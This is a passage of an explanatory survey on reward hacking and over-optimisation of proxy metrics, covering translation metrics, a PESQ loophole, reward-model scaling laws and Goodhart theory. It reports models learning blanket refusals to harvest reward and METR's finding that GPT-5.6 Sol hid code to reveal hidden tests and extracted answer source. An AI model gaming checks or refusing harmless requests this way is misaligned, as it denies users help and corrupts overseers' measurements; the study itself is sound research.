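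Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference. They found that it strongly distorts scores for individual translations, even scores from metrics that nobody had optimised directly. Many researchers now select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another, but this precaution is weaker if the metrics are related. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric to select translations and five others to evaluate them. For English to Japanese, it also uses human ratings, which are the most independent of these checks.

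A fall in another metric does not necessarily mean that the output got worse. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested five metrics as targets for English-to-German translation in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Selecting for COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5. Selecting for BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4. The researchers call this overfitting and found it with all five metrics.

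The fall in BLEU does not establish that the translations got worse, though. The main experiment has no human ratings, and Freitag and colleagues' translators had approved of changes that lowered BLEU far more. Selecting for COMET also raised all four remaining scores: chrF by 0.5 points, BERTScore by 0.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and COMETKiwi by 4.9.

### Speech trained on a listening score

Speech enhancement removes background noise from recordings. The simplest training target is squared error, which compares the output with a clean recording sample by sample, as pixel error does for images pixel by pixel. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) instead models human hearing to predict the rating a listener would give. Engineers designed it for telephone networks, and a newer standard, POLQA, has replaced it, but researchers still use PESQ widely.

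de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same network on each target. Ten audio experts then rated ten recordings from each version, along with the noisy originals.

| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | Listeners' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2nd |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 1st |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 3rd |

The PESQ-trained network sounded the worst despite having the best PESQ score, probably because it added high-pitched artefacts. Training on PESQ therefore lowered the final quality and introduced a new kind of error. Listeners judged only the finished networks, so the sound may have improved earlier in training. The researchers also warn that the loopholes a network exploits depend on its random starting weights.

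To look for other loopholes in PESQ, researchers trained a network to raise the score while distorting the signal as much as possible. The network added a loud click at the start of each recording. They then found that, even without a network, changing the first audio sample of each noisy file to 666 raised the average PESQ score from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

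The trick works because PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings, using the sum of their squared samples. In a three-second recording with 48,000 samples of typical size 0.05, the squares add up to 120. A click with a value of 666 adds about 444,000, so it dominates the loudness estimate and PESQ severely underestimates the remaining noise. PESQ does not score the click itself, because a later step multiplies the first sample by zero.

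Replacing the sum with a percentile of the squared samples made a version of PESQ almost immune to the click, and its scores still correlated at 0.973 with the original's. But this change would not have stopped the network trained on PESQ alone, which had exploited a different weakness.

In one further experiment, researchers tracked scores while directly adjusting the samples of six recordings to improve an imitation of PESQ that supplies gradients. For some recordings, the real PESQ score rose and then fell while the imitation's score kept improving. In these cases, the optimiser had over-optimised a proxy for PESQ, which is itself a proxy for listeners' judgements.

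### Rewards that check the answer

For some tasks, a program can check the result instead of predicting what people would think of it. It can compare a final answer with a known one, or run unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as expected. For open-ended tasks, a judge model can score responses against a rubric, but the judge can be a weak point. In the rubric experiments described earlier, a training judge's scores rose while a stronger judge's fell.

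How much a check helps depends on what it covers. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about charts. When the reward was for correct formatting alone, it rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Accuracy gained per unit of reward was 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards based on the answer. These ratios depend partly on each reward's scale, since doubling every reward value would halve the gain per unit without necessarily changing what a model learns. Accuracy still rose under the format reward, so by that measure the proxy was inefficient but not harmful.

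A second task did produce a decline. Models had to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. The outcome-only reward depended on whether the model refused, but not on what it said. A model gained 3 points for refusing a dangerous question and lost 3 for answering it. It gained 1.5 for answering a harmless question and lost 1.5 for refusing it. Although 64% of the training questions were harmless (415, against 234 dangerous ones), a model that refused everything would average about +0.12 and one that answered everything about −0.12, leaving aside small adjustments for length and repetition.

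The answer-aware reward added points for using the same words as a reference answer. A third version also gave points for mentioning things in the picture, identified by keyword matching. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the gold measure. It classified responses as reward hacking if, for example, they refused unnecessarily.

| Model size (parameters) | Outcome only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware with picture keywords |
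|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

After reinforcement learning with the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's responses were on average 0.98 points worse on a 10-point scale than before. The answer-aware reward improved the average response at every model size, though 26.4% of the largest model's responses still got worse. The results do not show where response quality peaks under either reward.

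The successful addition measured word overlap, much like ROUGE. It helped here because a stock refusal, the easiest shortcut, shares few words with a useful answer and so earned less reward. The picture keywords created another shortcut, since a model could name objects without using them in its reasoning.

On the chart task, Yao and colleagues replaced keyword matching with a judge model, and adding the picture check then lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information. But the comparison also changes the task, and the same model was both the training judge and the evaluator, so training and evaluation may share mistakes.

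### Gaming tests of software skill

Tests that run code can also reward the wrong behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported examples in June after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

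METR summarises performance as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
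| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs.

This evaluation shows that a model can game test-based scores. It did not compare training methods, so it does not establish whether training on tests caused the behaviour or whether a reward model would have led to less of it. METR also believes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

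## How much does a better reward model postpone the decline?

Developers usually improve a reward model by making it larger or training it on more comparisons. In experiments with gold models, both changes mean the policy reaches a higher quality before the decline begins, but the returns diminish quickly. A more accurate reward model also doesn't always produce a better policy, because reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the model scores the policy's answers as well as on whether it ranks them correctly.

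### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues trained proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons and optimised the same policy against each. They left two smaller proxies out of the results because these did little better than chance.

With best-of-n, both coefficients of the curve fitted to the gold score changed smoothly with the proxy's size. With reinforcement learning, the coefficient α, which sets the initial gain, was nearly the same for every proxy. The coefficient β, which sets how quickly losses offset that gain, fell as the proxy grew. According to this fit, a larger reward model barely changes the early improvement but delays the losses.

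A small decrease in β moves the peak much further out but raises it only slightly. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, reducing β by 10% moves the peak from about 7.4 nats to 11.5 but raises its height by only 12%.

The coefficients followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each tenfold increase in parameters reduced β by about the same amount. If this trend continued, β would eventually reach zero and the decline would disappear. But the sweep covers only a thousandfold range of sizes and gives no reason to expect the trend to hold that far.

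Gao and colleagues also tried a policy five times as large, with 6 billion parameters. It wrote better answers before optimisation and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, although the researchers had thought a larger policy might over-optimise faster. This suggests that the position of the peak depends mainly on the reward model, but the evidence is weak because it covers only two policy sizes.

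### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though the trends in α and β were less clean than those for model size.

Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. After 2,000, the validation loss was still 0.686, compared with 0.693 (ln 2) for random guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score.

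Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so the researchers warn that it may be specific to their set-up.

The same sweeps provide weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. If this is true, a developer with too few comparisons could use a larger model and check validation loss to see whether it made up for the shortage. However, the test used only n = 1,000, and two proxies with the same gold score there could still peak at different KL divergences.

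### A limit set by the number of comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias work out how much improvement M comparisons can support, however well a reward model uses them. They model optimisation as choosing from a large set of possible responses. Each response has a gold score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the policy can choose only relevant responses. Whoever selects the pairs to compare knows neither the gold scores nor the prompt.

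If the policy can move at most K nats from its starting point, its average gain in gold score is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit, and each has its own proof.

K limits the gain because raising the average score requires KL divergence. The starting policy chooses responses independently of their gold scores, so those scores follow the normal distribution. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats, whatever the method. A gain of two standard deviations therefore requires at least 2 nats, and a gain of four requires at least 8. Equivalently, a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), which matches the early rise with √KL in the experiments.

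The limit from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average score in expectation. Of the responses in the data, at most about 2pM are relevant to a particular prompt. Even with their exact gold scores, a policy could do no better than choose the best of them, and the highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response. The proof allows the policy to use the exact gold score of every response in the data, so the limit applies to any reward model and to both noisy and exact labels.

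Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses to get the full ranking. Ranking 1,000 responses takes 499,500 comparisons. The policy then chooses from the top of the ranking, as far as its KL budget allows. When M and K are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

Where the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, the gain grows extremely slowly. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm, which means raising the number inside it to the fourth power. With p near 1, that means going from a thousand comparisons to roughly a trillion (8 trillion with the formula's exact constants).

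| Comparisons (M) | Maximum gain in standard deviations, p = 1 | Maximum gain, p = 0.01 | KL divergence at which comparisons become the limit, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 7.6 nats |
| 1 million | 5.4 | 4.5 | 14.5 nats |
| 1 trillion | 7.5 | 6.9 | 28.3 nats |

Increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum by 38% when p is 1 and by 80% when p is 0.01. The gain is larger at the lower p because the first thousand comparisons cover so few relevant responses.

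The paper recommends letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. This rule gives developers a trend to follow but not an exact stopping point, because p is an idealised quantity that they have no obvious way to measure.

The formula limits how high the peak can be but does not describe the decline after it. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, each response's proxy score equals its expected gold score given the data, and optimising such a score harder never lowers the average gold score. On this account, the declines in experiments come from reward models that estimate those expected scores wrongly, and a larger M does not by itself guarantee good estimates.

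### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A chatbot wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score.

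They then fitted four curves to the results of ten proxies with 0.6 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

| Peak gold score grows in line with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The two logarithmic curves clearly fit the results best, but the results barely distinguish between them. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) plotted against log M is almost a straight line, departing from one by only about 4% of its total rise. The curves differ much more at larger M. Doubling the gain achieved with a thousand comparisons would take a million comparisons if the gain grew in proportion to log M, and a trillion if it grew in proportion to √(log M).

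The evidence for the square root is clearer with larger proxies. With error-free labels, the square root predicted their results significantly better than the plain logarithm did. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). All the fits include a free constant, so they do not test whether the gain is proportional to √(log M), as the theory implies. The proof therefore supports the square root more strongly than the data do.

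The proof assumes normally distributed gold scores, but the real ones were skewed on all four prompts the researchers examined. The law still fit, which suggests that it does not depend heavily on that assumption. A more serious limitation is that they never trained a policy. They imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to existing responses with high proxy scores. They also increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest data set covered only two prompts, and some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

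There is little sign of the threshold at 2,000 comparisons in these results, although about three of the ten proxies were trained on that many or fewer. These proxies started from newer language models, most of them far larger than Gao and colleagues' proxies, and such models may need fewer comparisons to begin learning.

### Do accuracy benchmarks predict results?

Few developers have the resources for sweeps of this kind, so many choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a score predicts later results. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

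The score predicted best-of-n results well. When 113 reward models each chose from 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, the correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) similarly reports that reward models with higher scores on its own benchmark produce larger best-of-n gains on code and mathematics.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained one policy against 17 reward models, and the benchmark scores distinguished only the weakest from the rest. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

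Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all. They descended from the same Llama model as the policy but had gone through different later training, which put them in a different lineage. Results also dropped when a reward model had learned from different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished model.

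*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that the original RewardBench was an even worse predictor. Among the top reward models, higher scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning. This may be because some developers had tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suggest this explanation because scores on the old and new versions agreed less for other developers' models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained themselves. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* adds that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies, and that the way researchers measure accuracy strongly affects how well it predicts the outcome.

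None of these benchmark results shows how long a better reward model postpones the decline. Best-of-16 amounts to only 1.8 nats of optimisation, too little to reach most of the peaks described earlier. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues report the best saved version of each policy, which leaves out any later fall in quality.

### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones, much as the most accurate image metrics were not always the best training targets. The researchers trained small language models to answer factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points. For relevance, accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%. Moderate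 accuracy worked best for all three criteria.

The evidence is weak because the policies were scored by other reward models, which were wrong 22 to 30% of the time. The model that scored relevance was 69.6% accurate, hardly better than the best reward model used in training. The researchers also picked the best results from a large grid of runs, and because the scores were noisy, some of those results will have come out on top by chance. They stopped each run when its KL divergence passed a threshold, so they compared the reward models only under limited optimisation.

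Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting. But they also found that the best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones, though for factuality the best one's scores varied less. Varied scores can speed up training, which could also explain at least part of the paradox.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

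A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between their scores. If a policy writes two answers equally often and they score 0.9 and 0.1, training shifts the policy strongly towards the first. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is equally accurate, but training changes the policy very little.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's answers to a prompt. In the example, it is 0.16 for the first pair and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so going from the first pair to the second would multiply this minimum time by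 about 12.

A developer can increase the variance by multiplying every score by a constant, so the comparison is fair only between reward models on a common scale. Even then, most of a reward model's range may be taken up by answers the policy never writes. For instance, it might score fluent answers near 1 and gibberish near −1. A policy that already writes fluently would then get nearly the same score for almost every answer.

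To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold measure. They trained some proxies on comparisons of the policy's own answers and others on answers from a public data set. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by moving the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
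|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the data set's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with scores moved closer | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy with low variance raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect proxies raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model.

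After one pass, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance but at −0.51 with accuracy on the data set's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is not a general rule.

High variance does not help if the scores are wrong. In a further experiment with four publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy score, but it was inaccurate and those gains did not carry over to the gold score. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, because the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly. This may also partly explain why lineage mattered in Malik and colleagues'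 experiments, though they did not test it.

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer however small the margin, so variance does not matter in the same way. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-n, which helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better.

### Slow learning is not over-optimisation

A policy trained on a reward model with low variance may have a low gold score because it has not finished learning. More training would then help, whereas it would make an over-optimised policy worse. A single measurement after a short run isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

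In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the imperfect proxies raised the gold score faster at first, but with longer training the score levelled off sooner than it did under the gold model, and in some cases could fall. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score with a smaller KL divergence. A less accurate reward model can therefore be better for a short run but worse for a long one.

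The source of the comparisons mattered as well. Reward models that were accurate on answers from the data set but not on the policy's own answers were poor training targets and tended to cause over-optimisation. Of the three imperfect reward models in the table above, the one trained only on the data set's answers was the most accurate on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's. A developer who measured accuracy only on the data set would have ranked the three in the wrong order.

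### Mediocre answers where training stalls

A reward model can also slow training by correctly giving a mediocre answer a middling score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simple model of reinforcement learning. In its basic form, the upward push on an answer equals its current probability times the amount by which its proxy score exceeds the policy's average.

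Suppose an excellent answer scores 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all other answers score −1. The policy's average score is then about −0.82. The excellent answer is 1.82 above the average and the mediocre one 1.62 above it, but the mediocre answer is a hundred times as probable, so the expected update towards it is about 89 times as large. Soon the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, and its average score approaches 0.8. By then the excellent answer is only 0.2 above the average and has become even rarer, so the policy almost stops changing.

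If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer would score above the average, and its probability would grow from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the beginning. They use this analysis to sort a reward model's errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Effect |
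|---|---|
| A poor answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, as it can lead to over-optimisation |
| A poor answer gets a middling score and is initially more probable than the best one | Harmful, as training can stall |
| An answer has the wrong score, but one below the policy's initial average | Usually benign |
| An answer that the initial policy almost never writes has the wrong score | Benign |
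| A mediocre answer gets a low score and is initially more probable than the best one | Can be beneficial |

The proof that errors on very rare answers are benign applies to a training run of fixed length. The initial probability an answer can have for its error to be benign shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is benign in a short run may be harmful in a long one. This matters because over-optimisation often involves answers that were rare at first, like the support chatbot's 300 useless steps.

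The theory also covers only a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a real language model. Shang and colleagues tested one of its predictions on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two instructions in each answer. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was initially much easier for the policy, the half-points could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally difficult, both rewards tended to work well. These patterns had exceptions, including cases where only the half-points worked.

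The categories also suggest a better way to score reward models. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make those answers more common. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and found that harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

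## What must a proxy match for optimisation to be safe?

Optimisation of any strength is safe if the proxy stays close to the true objective on every output the system can reach. Developers can usually check the match only on ordinary outputs. The protection this gives depends on how far optimisation moves from those outputs and on what kind of errors the proxy makes. In the formulas below, T(x) is the true value of an output x, P(x) is its proxy score, and the error is P(x) − T(x).

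### A small error on every output

Suppose the error is never larger than ε in either direction. Let a be the output with the highest true value and b the output with the highest proxy score. Then:

- T(b) ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ P(a) − ε, because b has the highest proxy score
- P(a) − ε ≥ T(a) − 2ε, because the proxy underrates a by at most ε.

The loss from choosing b instead of a is therefore at most 2ε. On a ten-point scale with errors of up to half a point, that is at most one point.

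The same argument works for any two outputs if the second has at least as high a proxy score as the first. So as long as the proxy score keeps rising, the true value stays within 2ε of its peak. Over-optimisation is still possible, but halving ε halves the largest possible decline. A constant error does no harm, since a proxy that overrates every output by 100 points leads to the same choices as a perfect one.

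Few proxies meet this condition. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that in many realistic cases the proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left drivers on the ramps with arbitrarily long commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data from ordinary traffic would not have revealed the error.

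### A small average error on ordinary outputs

A developer who measures the error on a sample of ordinary outputs learns its mean and its variance v. To see what these guarantee after optimisation, let π₀(x) be the probability of output x under the starting system and π(x) its probability under the optimised one. The change in the mean error is

E₀[(π(x)/π₀(x) − 1) × (error − mean error)],

where E₀ is the average over the starting system's outputs. This expression multiplies each output's error by the relative change in its probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. The mean error therefore rises by at most

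√(χ² × v), where χ² = E₀[(π(x)/π₀(x) − 1)²].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the system has moved. The true value must then rise by at least the gain in the proxy score minus √(χ²v).

For best-of-n, χ² is at most n − 1. The system can select an answer only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its starting probability, so π(x)/π₀(x) never exceeds n. The limit follows because χ² equals the average of this ratio over the selected answers, minus 1. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) gives a formula for a noisy version of best-of-n that implies the same limit. If the same answer rarely appears twice, the exact value for ordinary best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), about half the limit.

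The largest possible rise in the mean error is thus √(n − 1) times the typical error, √v. Halving the typical error allows about four times as many answers with the same guarantee, though the extra answers add only about 1.4 nats of KL divergence. The table shows the guarantee for two typical errors, assuming that the proxy scores of ordinary answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

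| n | Average gain in proxy score | Guaranteed true gain, typical error 0.1 | Guaranteed true gain, typical error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.51 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.08 | 1.66 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | None | None |

The guarantee rises and then disappears, but the true value need not, because the formula describes the worst case, in which errors are concentrated in the answers that selection favours.

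A simple example comes close to the worst case. Suppose that, before selection, one answer in 100 contains a trick that adds a point to its proxy score without making the answer better, and that this point is enough to beat any answer without the trick. All other scores are correct. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then 0.1, but best-of-100 selects an answer with the trick 63% of the time. This raises the mean error from 0.01 to 0.63, while the formula allows a rise of at most about 1.

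A cleverer way of selecting answers cannot remove this problem entirely. Jain and colleagues cite a lower bound proved by Huang and colleagues for methods that choose among a starting model's answers using their probabilities and proxy scores. For any such method and any average squared error, there is a true reward and a matching proxy for which the method falls short of a chosen comparison policy by at least

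¼√((1 + χ²) × average squared error),

where χ² measures how far the comparison policy is from the starting model. The more a policy relies on answers that the starting model rarely writes, the harder it is to match with an imperfect proxy.

A small KL divergence does not give the same protection. Suppose one output has a starting probability of one in a billion and the proxy overrates it by 100 points. If all other scores are correct, the typical error is only about 0.003 points. If training raises the output's probability to 10%, the mean error rises by 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 1.7 nats. The chi-squared divergence is about 10 million, which does reflect the risk.

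### Independent, normally distributed error

The worst case assumes that errors favour the wrong outputs. A much milder assumption is the one in Gao and colleagues' toy model, where the error is independent noise and both the noise and the true value are normally distributed. If both have mean 0 and the true value has variance 1, an output with proxy score p has an expected true value of

p / (1 + v),

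where v is the variance of the noise. With v = 1, a proxy score of 2 predicts a true value of 1. With v = 0.25, it predicts 1.6.

Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise that happens to raise the score, so the true value falls short of the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart. A better-matched proxy reduces the shortfall, but neither proxy causes the true value to decline.

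The correlation between the proxy and the true value weakens among the highest-scoring outputs, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, if the noise has a tenth of the true value's standard deviation, the correlation within the selected group stays positive until selection is stricter than about one in 5 × 10²¹, which no best-of-n system will come near.

A decline can therefore happen only if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, or if the errors depend on what the output is like.

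### Heavy-tailed error

An error distribution has a heavy tail if very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so. One example is a power law, whose density is proportional to x^−β for errors of size x. With such errors, optimising the proxy further can reduce the true value, even when the errors are independent of it.

Suppose true values range from 0 for a worthless output to 1 for a perfect one. To get a proxy score of 10, a worthless output needs an error of 10, while a perfect output needs an error of 9. The table shows how many times more likely the perfect output is than the worthless one to get a given score when errors are normal with variance 1, exponential with mean 1, or power-law with β = 3.5.

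| Proxy score | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 11 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | More than 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With normal errors, a perfect output's advantage over a worthless one keeps growing as scores rise, so stricter selection keeps finding better outputs. With exponential errors the advantage stays constant, which explains why the true value levels off in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model of that case. With power-law errors it disappears, because an error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99. Among the highest scores, a perfect output is then almost no more common than a worthless one.

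El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated the power-law case with an error whose standard deviation was 1/256 of the goal's, which gives a correlation of about 0.99999 between proxy and goal. Although the two agreed almost perfectly on ordinary outputs, the expected value of the goal rose and then fell sharply as selection became stricter, returning to the level it would have had with no selection.

Safety depends on how the tail of the errors compares with the tail of the true values. If exceptionally good outputs are more common than exceptionally large errors, an output with a very high score is usually very good. Even when the errors have the heavier tail, the decline in true value may begin too late to matter. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, the true values and the errors followed power laws with exponents of 7 and 3.5. The decline appeared only when selection reached about one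 output in four million, far beyond the largest n in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

When the proxy's error is independent of true value, selecting outputs above a proxy threshold never lowers the average true value, however heavy the error's tail. A better output needs less upward error to pass the threshold, so it is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Independent error alone therefore cannot explain a result such as the collapse in the legal-reasoning model's accuracy.

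If the error depends on the true value, the loss can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail for worse outputs. The highest proxy scores then come mostly from terrible outputs, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. A developer could therefore find the proxy unbiased and equally precise for good and bad outputs without detecting the problem.

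They also suggest that heavy-tailed errors could arise when a system changes its own environment. In their simulation, a recommender system shows content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy and the goal correlated at 0.8. But the version that did best on the proxy scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

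The paper does not treat this as compelling evidence about real systems. The simulation's scoring rule also makes extreme scores likely. A single recommendation that almost exactly matches the user's taste can add as many as 100,000 points, so a small mistake about the drift can turn a huge score into a tiny one.

### Relationships that change outside the ordinary range

A proxy's errors can also depend on the output because its relationship to the true objective may hold for ordinary outputs but not for unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart and distinguish two causes. The proxy may be too simple an approximation of a relationship that is the same everywhere, or the relationship itself may change beyond a certain point.

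An invented example shows the first cause. Suppose the true value of a report x pages long is x − x²/10, and all existing reports are at most one page long. Longer reports are better within that range, and if lengths are evenly spread, length and true value have a correlation of 0.9996. If a developer then optimises for length, true value rises until reports reach five pages, then falls. It reaches zero at ten pages and is negative beyond that.

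This example contains no noise, so collecting more one-page reports would not make length a safer proxy. A closer approximation would help only if the data showed the slight curve, which lowers the value of a one-page report by 0.1. The data-limited law for reward models does not cover this failure.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the second cause with wind-speed instruments. An instrument's readings may track wind damage well in ordinary weather, but if it reads too low in winds above its design limit, that relationship changes.

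### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy may also leave out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of features, such as the quality and variety of the content a website recommends. The true value increases with every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. All features use limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level.

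"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above that level, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the state could not be final.

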